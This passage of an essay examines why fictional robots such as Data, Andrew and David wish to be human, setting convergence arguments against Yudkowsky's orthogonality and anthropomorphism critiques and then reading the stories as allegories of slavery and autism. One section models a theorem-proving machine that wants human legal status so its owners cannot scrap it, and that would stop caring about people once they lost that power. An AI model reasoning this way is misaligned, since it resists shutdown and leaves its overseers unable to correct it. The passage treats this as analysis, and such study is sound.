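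Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen uses an example from Derek Parfit and Sharon Street about a woman named Hortense, who minds pain as much as anyone, except that she never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent needs plans that its future selves will go along with.

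It isn't clear, though, what counts as a program's future self. A program can copy itself, or swap memories and skills with another program. Bostrom suggests that we might tell such programs apart by their goals, and he calls a series of programs with the same goal a "teleological thread". Petersen says that, if so, the paperclip machine has no deep reason to distinguish a later version of itself from a separate program that carries on its work.

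He then extends the argument back to the machine's designers. They passed their aims on to it, just as it passes its aims on to its successors, so finding out what they wanted is at least part of finding out what it wants. People want paperclips to hold paper together, so the machine will aim at useful paperclips, which gives it a reason to leave people and paper in the world.

Petersen considers the possibility that the designer might be a villain, and imagines a mad scientist who wants revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store, by turning everything and everyone into paperclips. But she too inherited goals from other people, and a machine that sees no sharp line between its goals and hers will see none between hers and everyone else's. It would have to find a goal that fits all of them together as well as possible, and Petersen thinks that working out your goals this way "plausibly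 just is ethical reasoning".

The argument depends mostly on the step backwards to the designers, which Petersen says he added himself, and that step is open to doubt. A woman whose parents had her so that someone would take over the family shop can understand this and still become a dentist. Petersen could reply that she has other desires to weigh against theirs, whereas a machine that is still working out its goal has little else to go on. That may be true at first, but a machine would have to be very capable before it could reason about teleological threads, and by then its training might have given it wants that it had no reason to give up.

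Petersen concedes that coherence alone wouldn't be enough, because Allan Gibbard's "thoroughly coherent Caligula", who wants as much suffering in the world as possible, does not seem to contradict himself. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could specify one kind of paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions, the machine would have nothing to learn, and we would "still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, which he thinks is high enough to affect how much money people should spend on the danger.

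If any of these arguments from reason worked, it would show that a machine would treat people as morality requires, but not that it would want what people want, let alone want to be a person. Petersen's machine does not need companionship or salty snacks, which are his examples of wants that evolution gave us.

Treating people as morality requires may not always mean taking their side, either. Petersen's machine would weigh the goals of all creatures, which might benefit chickens. Dung mentions that a perfectly moral superintelligence would bring about human extinction if extinction were morally good, and he thinks that in that case we probably ought not to resist. Less alarmingly, a commentator at Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, suggests that a machine more capable than people could have different duties from theirs.

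### The argument from upbringing

According to the argument from upbringing, a machine that learned language and conduct among people would come to want many of the things they want, as a child does. A child who learns to talk also learns what the people around her praise, resent and hope for, and by the time she is grown she wants many of the same things.

Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, includes a machine's "developmental growth, education and mature life world" among the things that could make it friendly. A commenter on a blog post by Häggström (2022) objects that giving an AI our values would enslave it, and gets the reply that raising children to share our values would then be slavery too. A reader commenting on a post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) writes that real AIs will be "machines created and raised by human beings in a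 human world" and won't pursue a single goal in the way that Yudkowsky fears.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the fullest case in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, though he is writing about education in general, not childhood. He doesn't claim that intelligence and goals always match, since some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy, literature and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks that when intelligence and goals are this mismatched, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart." He jokes that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a play on the right angle that gives the orthogonality thesis its name.

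His main evidence is the history of education, which has made people better at getting what they want and, he thinks, has also improved what they want. He credits it with widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. If knowledge generally improves people in this way, he finds it odd to suppose that a machine could master all of moral philosophy, even if only to deceive us better, and never use it to question its goal of making paperclips. He accepts that this is possible but doesn't think it is obvious.

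He also treats the Second World War as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted the cleverer people. This is weaker evidence than he thinks, because several of the scientists he lists were refugees from the Nazis and would have had a strong reason to join the other side even if they had cared nothing for morality.

The history of education is better evidence, but it is only about human beings. Children come to their first lessons already able to feel hurt, love their parents and want approval, and teaching may work by extending these concerns. Knowing what people want doesn't make someone want it too. An anthropologist can learn a community's language well enough to predict what its members will find shameful, and go home without feeling ashamed of any of it. Confidence tricksters understand other people's hopes better than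 most of us do. So the argument depends on whether a machine would have any concerns for an upbringing to extend, and neither Aaronson's history nor the comparison with children can settle that. Experiments could partly answer the question for language models, which learn from human writing but have had nothing like a childhood.

If the argument worked, it would establish more than the argument from reason does. A machine that had taken on the goals of the people around it would want much of what humans want. It would probably also care about some humans, but not necessarily all, since people pass on their grudges as well as their affections.

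It is also the only one of the three arguments that could easily lead to the wish to be human. A machine that grew up in a family, with the family's ideas about who matters, might well want to count as one of them. Andrew's and David's stories both fit this pattern. But a child can admire her elders without wanting to be exactly like them, and a machine that was raised well might be content to remain a machine that people liked.

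### The argument from design

The economist Bryan Caplan gave Vox a short version of this argument, which Econlib reprinted. He said that AI, "like domesticated animals, is designed to serve the interests of the creators", so it is no scarier than the people behind it. He would fear an AI in North Korean hands as much as a long-range missile, but he calls the idea that AI might turn on mankind paranoid.

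The reasoning is that evolution shaped human motives without regard to anyone's convenience, whereas engineers choose a machine's motives and can scrap a design they don't like. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, similarly says that we have to accept the competitive motives we evolved with but can design the motives of our machines. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes Bostrom's view that making a machine behave ethically is an especially hard part of building it.

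Hibbard doesn't expect machines to have good motives just because people design them, and he calls for a broad political movement to regulate those motives. He is right to doubt this, because the makers may have bad purposes, as Caplan himself says, or may have good purposes and fail to build them in. Petersen repeats Bostrom's example of the second problem, in which people tell a machine to make them smile and it paralyses their facial muscles.

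Even if the builders succeeded, the machine's goals would suit them without being the same as theirs. A sheepdog wants to herd sheep but not to own a farm, and the farmer would gain nothing by breeding a dog that wanted one. Similarly, a company has no obvious reason to give a warehouse robot a desire for status or a long retirement. Makers of companion robots might be an exception, since their customers may want affection in return, which is how David comes to love Monica.

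The argument from design therefore supports something like care for humans, or at least for paying customers. It counts against the wish to be human, because few people would buy a machine that had it. Dietrich and colleagues also object on moral grounds to building a machine with a human-like psychology. Such a machine could suffer and would probably fear death, and they think that building one to do our work would amount to building a slave. They prefer machines that work well in teams with people, and they think such machines would need some psychology of their own, including a motive to cooperate.

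### Caplan and Yudkowsky

Caplan sounds like a believer in convergence, but he turned out not to be one when Yudkowsky pressed him in March 2016. Caplan had asked why AI gave Yudkowsky nightmares when so many other possible disasters didn't. Yudkowsky replied with four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied:

1. Intelligence can serve any simply stated goal, AIs are "not automatically nice", and moral internalism is false.
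2. A machine can harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else.
3. AIs might become much more capable than people, perhaps very quickly.
4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.

Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge, but assumed it meant roughly the same thing. He agreed with the second outright. He rejected the third, at least in spirit, because he thought the economist Robin Hanson had won an earlier debate with Yudkowsky about sudden leaps in machine intelligence.

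Caplan also argued that AIs not being automatically nice is a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature or species is automatically nice, and humanity certainly isn't. He said Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because many governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, and these scared him no more than un-nice governments already did. Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be dangerous, that it would never become much smarter than people, or that nobody would build one by accident.

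Caplan and Yudkowsky agree that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine kind. Caplan told Vox that dogs aren't automatically nice either, but breeders have made most of them so, and he expects engineers to manage the same with AI. Yudkowsky compares the task to sending a probe to Neptune, where the designers can't rehearse the whole journey on Earth and can't repair the probe if it stops receiving their corrections. Dog breeders have had thousands of years and could always try again with the next litter.

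The following January, Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet. Caplan (2017) reports that he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan's later post on Bet On It, *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, is again about speed. He observes that even very clever people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to get any cleverer, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, but neither point bears on whether a very clever machine would be nice.

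Yudkowsky is the one who allows a small chance that the argument from reason is right. His list of surprises that could save the world includes the possibility that he is wrong to reject moral internalism.

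## Why safety writers call the wish a misleading assumption

Yudkowsky had been complaining about the feelings of fictional machines for almost twenty years when he argued with Caplan in 2016. He thinks writers who give a robot human motives are usually making a mistake about how minds work, and that people who take the mistake seriously worry about the wrong things. His argument is about human motives in general, so anyone who wants to use it against the wish to become human has to work out how it applies to that case.

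### Machines with repressed emotions

Yudkowsky (1997) made fun of fictional machines with deeply repressed feelings in *Emotions*, a post to a mailing list for the Extropians, a group of future-technology enthusiasts. He traced these characters to the way people imagine computers. Suppose a man tries to imagine being Deep Thought, an early chess computer. He knows it has no emotions, so he imagines suppressing his own, which is easy because people do it all the time. To get it right, he would also have to suppress his memories, language and ability to plan, but he can't imagine doing that. The machine he imagines therefore seems to be holding its feelings in.

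He did predict that computers would have emotions, long before they could reason as well as we do. Dogs have emotions, but only people can reason in a sophisticated way, so he concluded that emotions were easier to build. He thought the only obstacle was that nobody had found a way to make money from giving computers emotions. The post doesn't mention the wish to be human.

Four years later, Yudkowsky (2001) argued on different grounds in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a paper on how to design a benevolent AI. Its list of film clichés includes "All AIs behave like emotionally repressed humans." Film AIs ask about tears and laughter but don't understand the explanation. A good AI instantly gains all the negative human emotions when it turns evil, and an evil AI that turns good gradually gains the full range of human emotions.

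Data fits much of this, since he turns against his friends in "Descent" when he begins to feel emotion. Yudkowsky also complains that film AIs report figures more precisely than anyone needs, as Data does when he says he was tempted for 0.68 seconds.

The list doesn't include the wish to be human. The closest item is the cliché about the reformed machine, because in those plots a machine becomes more like a person as it becomes good. If film robots are written as people who are holding something back, it isn't surprising that some of them want to stop holding it back.

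Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2008 essay, *Points of Departure*. According to a summary on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, he argued that Hollywood's "emotionless" AIs are slightly altered humans who mostly act as though they were repressing their emotions. When LessWrong's readers discussed the essay again some years later, one offered David as an exception, calling him "a weird and inhuman beta version of a little boy". This seems half right. No boy would sit in front of a statue repeating the same request until the sea froze, but David is asking for his mother's love, which is a very human thing to want.

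### How a writer gives a robot human wants

Yudkowsky's argument about where these motives come from has four steps:

1. Human motives are complicated, and we have them because of the particular lives our ancestors led.
2. Nothing so complicated appears in a machine by itself.
3. People predict what another mind will do by imagining themselves in its place.
4. A writer who imagines being a robot therefore gives it human motives, and doesn't notice doing so.

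To show how particular our motives are, Yudkowsky describes four hunter-gatherers who want to be chief. One admits that he wants the perks, so nobody has a reason to support him. Another wants to help the tribe but expects to do about as well as anyone else, and so has nothing special to promise. The third wants the perks but lies and says she would do the best job, and her neighbours have evolved to detect lies. The last wants to help the tribe, and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far better than his rivals. He wins, so over many generations evolution favours people who overrate themselves.

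A machine has no such history. Yudkowsky says it would be as likely to start favouring a tadpole in a puddle as to favour itself. He qualifies this by saying that a malfunction is more likely to make a machine value one of its own parts than a tadpole, but he sees no reason why that malfunction should be more likely to last.

He explains resentment in the same way. For millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates, so we evolved to notice exploitation and to mind having low status. Andrew minds these things too. He objects to a world where two strangers can order him to undress, and he wants the same standing as the people around him. But U.S. Robots built Andrew to do housework, so this evolutionary explanation doesn't apply to him.

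In an imaginary exchange in the same paper, someone asks what would happen if an AI decided to do something only a human would want to do. Yudkowsky answers that the AI won't want to, because the instinct behind such a want is a complex adaptation, and complex adaptations "don't materialize in source code". He leaves the specific want blank so that the reply applies to any such want.

People have no instinct to become human, because they already are. Evolution did give them related wants, such as wanting to belong and to be admired. A robot would need some of these wants, and would also have to believe that becoming human would satisfy them. So the wish to become human is, if anything, less likely to arise in a robot by itself than an ordinary human want.

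Yudkowsky's imaginary questioner then objects that engineers can only build AIs by evolution, so AIs will end up with our instincts anyway. Yudkowsky replies that engineers would also have to reproduce the conditions our ancestors lived in. To get self-serving beliefs like those of the would-be chief, they would need a society in which programs could cooperate, compete and lie, and in which each program had something like a face that gave away what it believed. He didn't think anyone could do that by accident.

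This argument is a good reply to someone who expects evolution to repeat itself, but it is weaker if engineers train a machine on human writing, because human motives have shaped that writing and the machine may be able to copy them.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Humans in Funny Suits* argues that we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their places. A human brain is too complicated to predict by working out what each part will do, but we each have a similar brain and can set it to imitate someone else's. If you know that a man is angry with you, you can roughly predict what he will do by imagining being angry, even if you feel calm. Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference".

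Yudkowsky argues that using our own minds as a model for others works badly when those minds aren't like ours. He imagines an alien with no sense of humour that watches the Marx Brothers and can't understand why anyone would choose to. Deciding that the alien just needs funnier jokes would be like speaking English more loudly and slowly to foreigners. Science fiction writers make this mistake whenever they create an alien that thinks like a modern American, and Yudkowsky says that even a creature of pure crystal can be a "human in a funny suit". He expects the AIs in these stories to get angry and to show it with a human expression. He doesn't mention robots who want to be human.

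The best illustration comes from *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The covers of old pulp magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off beautiful women, but never men carrying off giant bugs. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that nobody involved had worked out why a giant insect would be attracted to a woman. They think the illustrator put himself in the monster's place and found the woman attractive, so the monster's behaviour seemed natural to him. He would have noticed something odd if the monster had wanted to mate with a pine tree or a bag of pasta.

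The supplement's discussion of these covers doesn't mention the wish to be human either, but the example would apply to it. Most people find it natural that Data wants to be human. A series about an android who wanted to be a horse would have to explain why, although horses and humans are both living animals and an android is not. Perhaps we don't need Data's wish explained because being human seems to us the obvious thing to want.

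Publishers wanted men to buy their magazines, though, and a cover showing a beautiful woman in danger would help sell them regardless of what the illustrator thought about insects. Storytellers may likewise have had their own reasons for giving robots the wish to become human. Kubrick deliberately took *Pinocchio* as his model, Data's creators wanted an observer of human beings, and Asimov wrote a robot surgeon who doesn't share Andrew's wish. None of them seems to have supplied the wish without noticing. Yudkowsky's explanation probably fits audiences better, since they accept the wish without needing much of a reason.

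### A human with something missing

The supplement also covers the opposite mistake of expecting every machine to behave like a stereotype of a machine, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanomorphism. In 1989 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, told an interviewer, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He believed chess took intuition and imagination, and he didn't think a machine could have either.

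In February 1996 Kasparov played Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, and it sacrificed a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won the match and decided that the machine's intelligence was inflexible, but lost to it the following year. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that he had pictured a chess computer as a human player without intuition, who would find the logical moves and miss the creative ones. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions for winning moves, without dividing them into logical and creative ones, and some of the moves it found struck people as inspired.

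Some safety writers also argue that an ambitious young chess player who suddenly lost all desire to win would play much worse, because human players depend on that desire. Deep Blue never had any passion for chess and didn't need it, because it chose its moves in a different way.

Data minds having no emotions, although, unlike the Tin Woodman, he never lost any. His wish makes sense if his writers imagined him as a human being with the feelings taken out, who would know that something was missing. An android whose mind worked in its own way might not miss human feelings, just as Deep Blue had no desire to win at chess and did not miss it.

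Yudkowsky and Soares find a similar confusion in *The Matrix*, where the machines look down on human emotion. They suggest that people arrive at this idea by assuming first that a machine must be cold inside because it is cold outside, and then that it would find messy human feelings disgusting, even though disgust is itself a feeling. Elsewhere in the supplement, in *Won’t AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, they reject the idea that an AI's thinking has to share the qualities we associate with computers, just as our own thinking doesn't have to resemble the chemistry that produces it.

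Yudkowsky admits that he used to take the human mind as his starting point too. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalls that in 2002 he could imagine improving on it but not departing from it altogether. He compares this to thinking that a flying machine needs feathers because you don't understand flight. He was embarrassed to say that trying to write a science fiction story had corrected his mistake.

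### How many kinds of mind there could be

Yudkowsky has a broader argument against expecting any particular motive in a machine. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. It has hardly changed in two billion years because so much else in living cells depends on it. A human and a petunia therefore have quite a lot in common, but two AIs need not share anything of the kind. Yudkowsky says they might be less alike than you and a petunia.

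He asks the reader to imagine a map of all possible minds. Every human who has ever lived fits inside one tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. Around the dot is a region of minds that are cleverer than ours but still recognisably people, and around that is a region of whatever those people might grow into. Everything else on the map is stranger. He says that people who ask what "AIs" will want are treating nearly the whole map as one kind of thing.

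He then considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There could be about two to the power of a trillion of these, a number with some 300 billion digits. A claim about all of them is false if there is one exception, so it has an enormous number of chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has just as many chances to be true.

The claim that every intelligent machine would want to be human is therefore almost certainly false. So is the claim that none ever would, since at least one of the many possible minds probably wants this. Yudkowsky accepts this point in general terms, and warns against saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

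The map doesn't show which minds people will build. Most possible books are strings of random letters, but almost no library books are, because authors don't choose letters at random.

In his reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, printed with that chapter in a 2012 book, the philosopher Colin Allen agrees that engineers, like evolution, explore only a tiny part of the possible designs. But he thinks Yudkowsky leaves out how they do it. Engineers choose an existing platform, modify inherited designs, and test repeatedly. Allen also objects that Yudkowsky asks readers to skip ahead to superhumanly intelligent AI without explaining how it gets there. He thinks we can't assess the dangers without knowing the route, because a superhuman AI that grew out of self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from one that grew out of military robots.

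Allen doesn't say that the inherited designs resemble human beings, so his reply alone doesn't make the wish more likely. It shifts the question to what engineers start from. Deep Blue's designers started from methods for searching chess positions, and nobody expected it to want a body. If engineers started with a detailed copy of a living person's brain, the copy might want a body very much.

Phil Goetz, commenting under Yudkowsky's essay, objected to its comparison between humans and petunias. He accepted that there are a great many possible minds, but denied that shared ATP synthase helps to show it. He pointed out that every English document contains the word "the", yet nobody concludes that *Hamlet* has more in common with an English restaurant menu than with a play in another language. Goetz is right that sharing a component tells us little about overall likeness. A petunia shares our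 ATP synthase but doesn't want anything, and a machine that shared none of our biology could still want some of the things we want.

In *Singin’ the Android Blues*, a blogger for the religious magazine First Things accepts Yudkowsky's map but draws a gloomier conclusion. The blogger says AI researchers should give up the film-makers' idea that machines will be "like people but different". But the blogger is also astonished by the hubris of researchers who plan "Benevolent Goal Architectures", and thinks it naive to believe that we can predict where on the map a machine will end up. The blogger praises Yudkowsky for the map without mentioning that "Benevolent Goal Architectures" comes from the subtitle of his 2001 paper.

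If we couldn't predict anything about what a machine would end up wanting, we couldn't rule out the wish to be human. We could only say that it was one of very many possibilities and that nobody had given a reason to expect it.

### A machine that only wants to prove theorems

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a more careful version of the same idea. He claims only that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent machine whose only goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Because the thesis is about which combinations are possible in principle, it doesn't predict which ones engineers are likely to produce.

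Yudkowsky's own version, which Caplan quotes in their exchange, explains why someone might believe this. An agent that reasons about means and ends can look for ways to achieve whatever goal it has. A better street map helps a burglar as much as a postman, without changing what either of them wants to do.

The thesis therefore allows for a machine like Data, a brilliant android whose final goal is to be human. But nobody could have predicted his wish from his intelligence, and if engineers made him smarter, he would only get better at pursuing whatever he already wanted.

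A machine with some other final goal could still want to be human as a means. Suppose a machine wants only to prove theorems, and proves 1,000 a year. If it became human it would prove 10 a year for 50 years, or 500 in all. Whether it should want to be human depends on how long it can expect to run as a machine:

| Time left as a machine | Theorems if it stays a machine | Theorems if it becomes human | Effect of becoming human |
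|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 100,000 | 500 | 99,500 fewer |
| 6 months | 500 | 500 | none |
| 3 months | 250 | 500 | 250 more |

If a machine whose final goal is to prove theorems can run for a century, becoming human would leave it proving far fewer of them. If its owners plan to scrap it in three months, and would never scrap a human being, becoming human would let it prove more. Its final goal is the same in both cases, but whether it wishes to become human depends on its owners' plans.

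The machine would gain by becoming human only if it were very sure that it was about to be scrapped. Suppose its owners will scrap it in three months with probability *p*, and that otherwise it will run for a century. If it stays a machine, it can expect to prove 250*p* + 100,000(1 − *p*) theorems. This is fewer than the 500 it could prove as a human only if *p* is greater than about 99.75%. Even a one per cent chance of running for a century would make staying a machine the better choice.

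A machine that only wanted to prove theorems would do better to ask for a human's legal status but not a human body. If the law protected it from its owners and left its body alone, it could go on proving 1,000 theorems a year for a century. It would have no reason to want human feelings unless they helped with mathematics. Of the three famous robots, it is most like Andrew when he worries that someone could order his dismantling, but it would never have made his bargain with the World Legislature.

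Yudkowsky reasons about friendship in much the same way in his 2001 paper. He says a machine that lives among people who can help or hurt it has a reason to get along with them, even if its final goal is to build a 200-foot cheesecake. But the reason lasts only while people and machines are roughly equal in power. Human friends stay loyal when they no longer benefit from it, and Yudkowsky thinks a machine would do so only if somebody had designed it to. Similarly, the theorem machine might be eager to join human society while its owners could scrap it, and stop caring once they couldn't.

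### What people expect from a machine with human motives

Yudkowsky (2006) begins a draft chapter on global risks by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Attributing human motives to a machine makes it seem easy to understand. In 2001 he wrote that every proposal he had heard for regulating AI involved some supposedly unbreakable feature, usually along the lines of Asimov's Laws. He thought people made these proposals because they imagined an AI with a natural desire for dominance that would have to be restrained. He expected such rules to be unworkable and aimed instead to build a machine that wanted to behave well.

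Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same standard to arguments that favour their side. They believe AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but in the supplement they reject the suggestion that AIs will do this in revenge for unpaid work. They expect a machine that is indifferent to us and kills us as a side effect of pursuing something else, or because killing us is useful to it.

The wish to be human would mislead audiences by reassuring them. A robot who longs to be like us already thinks well of us, so an audience that has learned about robots from Data may not wonder whether a machine would care about people at all. Whether audiences do learn this from him is a separate question. Yudkowsky has objected in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* to debates about AI that start from *Terminator*.

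### Whether a machine without longings could understand us

In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2011), Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman criticized Yudkowsky's approach. They quote his dismissal of the idea that robots would be resentful, and ask what follows if machines really are so different from us. We might not understand them at all, and then we could hardly guarantee that they would treat us well. Or they might be like us without our vices, but Keiper and Schulman doubt that anyone knows how to build that. They also point out that Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness is nearly the same as Asimov's first two Laws, except that Yudkowsky wants robots to follow the rules willingly.

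Safety writers think friendliness requires a great deal of knowledge about people. Suppose a couple leave a robot to look after their children, and one child asks for ice cream. The robot would have to weigh the child's health against his wishes. It might have to consider whether he has had his dinner, and whether he is so sad that only ice cream will cheer him up. It would also have to decide how much force to use if he started eating without permission.

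Keiper and Schulman argue that a machine can't comprehend human longings unless it has longings of its own. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs, and that hunger, fear and love turn things in the world into goals. They conclude that a being without longings very similar to ours "cannot be our friend".

The claim that a machine must share people's feelings to understand them seems too strong. A father who can't stand ice cream can still tell how badly his daughter wants some, though this may be because he longs for other things. But Deep Blue, which had no intuition, found moves that Kasparov could explain only by intuition. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could likewise understand people without sharing their feelings. They expect a very capable AI to know exactly what its operators meant, and they worry that it won't care.

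Keiper and Schulman are more convincing about friendship. Someone who could predict all your moods but didn't care about any of them wouldn't be much of a friend. But this doesn't mean that a friendly machine would have to want to be human. Dogs get hungry and frightened and become attached to people, and many people consider a dog a friend without thinking it wants to be human.

Yudkowsky was closer to his critics on this point than they suggest. In 2001 he conceded that the selfless AIs he wanted to build first might be boring company, but asked, "So what?" He wanted them to make the world safe, and "then come the friends and drinking companions." Afterward, he thought, people could ask the machines to become humanlike, or to experiment with humanlike emotions, with other AIs standing by in case something went wrong.

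## The view that these stories are about people, not machines

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky accused science fiction writers of a failure of imagination, using *Star Trek* as one example. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Humans in Funny Suits*, put the essay up for discussion again on LessWrong, a reader with the username OrphanWilde objected that Yudkowsky had failed to imagine what science fiction is for. OrphanWilde wrote that the accusation would be fair if the writers were trying to show how a meeting with real aliens would go. But if they wanted to tell stories about humanity, humans in funny suits serve the purpose because they are "more meaningful to humans".

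The comment is about aliens, but it applies equally to robots. On this view, the robot stands for a kind of person, usually someone whom other people don't fully accept or a child who is growing up, and its wish is one that such a person might have. The people who invented the characters Andrew, David and Data weren't predicting that machines would want to be human.

Asimov, at least, doesn't seem to have thought of himself as a forecaster. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his robot story collection *Robot Visions* (1990), his essays in the book describe his surprise that real robots appeared in his lifetime.

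### Andrew and civil rights

The title of "The Bicentennial Man" came before the idea of writing about a robot. In January 1975 a fan named Naomi Gordon proposed an anthology for the two-hundredth anniversary of the United States, in which every story would start from the phrase "the bicentennial man". Liptak quotes Asimov's memoir, in which Asimov says he wanted to avoid writing about 1976 and chose a two-hundredth birthday instead. That meant "either a man with an elongated lifespan, or a robot." The anthology fell through, and the editor Judy-Lynn del Rey published the story in February 1976.

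This is good evidence that Asimov didn't start by asking what robots would want. But it is weak evidence for the usual reading of the story as an allegory of the struggle for civil rights, because he doesn't mention civil rights either.

Jason Ellis argues for this reading in an essay on the 1999 film Bicentennial Man, which he wrote as a doctoral student for a book that was never published and later posted on his website, Dynamic Subspace. He compares Asimov's story to the autobiographies of former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass. Andrew earns money from his work and offers it to his owner for his freedom, as Equiano did. Thomas Jefferson wrote that American slaves were "dull, tasteless, and anomalous" in imagination, and that he had never seen one produce even the beginnings of a painting or sculpture. People expect as little of robots, but Andrew's carvings prove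 them wrong.

Ellis gives most weight to the two young men who stop Andrew on his way to the library. They reason that if he belongs to nobody, he might as well be theirs. This reminds Ellis of former slaves who travelled with manumission papers, which proved they were free, because they feared being enslaved again. He thinks this threat explains why Andrew goes on trying to become human.

Liptak doubts that slavery inspired Asimov's robots. He says they simply exist, as workers and servants in an idyllic post-war America. But Ellis can point to "Runaround" (1942), where characters call robots "boy", as white Americans used to call black men. And whether or not Asimov began with the parallel in mind, he draws it himself when Li-hsing compares Andrew to the groups who have had to fight for their rights.

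The allegory fits Andrew's wish for freedom better than his wish to be human. Gizmodo's *Am I Not A Man and A Brother?*, which discusses Andrew and Data together, takes its title from a slogan of the movement against slavery. The man in the slogan wants other people to admit that he is already human. Andrew makes a similar appeal when he demands to know in what way he is not a human being, and lists his shape, his organs and his contributions to art, literature and science. But unlike Equiano and Douglass, who were always human, Andrew had to acquire the shape and the organs, and he has to arrange his own death before anyone agrees.

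Andrew's victory also does nothing for other robots, whereas Douglass campaigned to free everybody. Gizmodo suggests that Andrew wins partly because the company has made sure there will be no more robots like him, so the law doesn't have to free every robot in service. Ellis himself says that Andrew's success oversimplifies what people of colour have faced.

Florentine's story is much closer than Andrew's to stories about passing. In Nella Larsen's novel *Passing* (1929), a light-skinned black woman lives as white and hides her origins from her white husband. Florentine lives in disguise as a woman and would lose her family if people found out. Andrew's new body looks human enough for him to do something similar, but he petitions the Legislature openly.

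The 1999 film changed the allegory by having Andrew ask for the right to marry. Ellis connects this with *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 case in which the Supreme Court struck down laws against interracial marriage, and with the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996, which allowed states to ignore same-sex marriages from other states. He called the film prophetic some years before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. He is less impressed by the film as a whole, which leaves out the two young men and never puts Andrew in danger. He also notes that its cast is overwhelmingly white. The two prominent exceptions are a jazz singer and the President who declares Andrew human.

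### Data as an outsider

"The Measure of a Man" refers to slavery explicitly. Guinan, the ship's bartender, helps Picard see that an army of copies of Data would be an army of slaves. Casting Whoopi Goldberg, a Black actress, as Guinan makes the point hard to miss. In court, Picard asks Louvois whether she is prepared to condemn Data, and all who come after him, to "servitude and slavery". When Riker switches Data off, he says that Pinocchio is broken, and Grech notes that he calls Data "it". The writers clearly wanted their audience to think about how people have treated one another.

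Slavery is the subject of one episode, though, and for most of the series Data is a more ordinary outsider, who is good at his job and baffled by small talk. His creators intended this and modeled him on Spock. Brand (2026) points out in *Constructed representation* that every *Star Trek* series has at least one such character, partly because the crew can explain things to the audience by explaining them to the outsider.

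Many autistic viewers have recognised themselves in Data, although nobody wrote him as autistic. The film scholar Ina Rae Hark, whom Brand cites, lists the traits that encourage this: Data misreads social cues, is undiplomatically frank and speaks in a stilted way. An autistic student writing in The Bowdoin Orient, a college newspaper, recalls that Spock and Data were often the only people they could relate to as a child.

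Katherine Taylor explains the attraction in more detail in *I Am Not A Robot* (2021), an article on the official *Star Trek* site. As a child she didn't know that she was autistic, and she remarks that Data at least had the luxury of knowing what he was. She writes that autistic people learn social skills by repetition to pass as what others consider normal, and that people still call them robotic. Data practises whistling and laughing in much the same way. He also has to prove in court that he can think and decide for himself, and Taylor compares this to the position of autistic people, especially those who don't speak.

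The scene that mattered most to Taylor was the one in which Data, despite his wish to be human, turns down Q's offer to make him so. It taught her that she didn't have to be like everyone else to be real. The Trek.fm podcast episode *Autistic representation in Star Trek* uses a similar moment, in which a visitor tells Data that perhaps he is "just different" and that this is not a sin.

These viewers value Data for trying to understand people while remaining what he is. This reading is selective, since he keeps wanting to be human for years after he refuses Q's offer. Others find the wish harder to overlook, and *Murderbot an Autistic Coded Robot Done Right* (2022) criticizes stories like his for letting a non-human earn respect only by resembling humans.

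Brand calls what the fans do "constructed representation", meaning that they build an autistic character out of details that the writers included for other reasons. Brand found examples by searching autism communities on Reddit, YouTube and Tumblr, so the article shows that some viewers see Data as autistic, but not how many. Fans aren't the only people who do this. In a book of 21 essays about autism in film and television, just over half find autism in works whose makers hadn't intended it.

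Brent Spiner, who played Data, has said that many people at conventions told him about it. He is glad he didn't know much about it while making the series, because he would otherwise have pushed the writers to address it directly, and "it could have ruined the entire thing".

### David as an unwanted child

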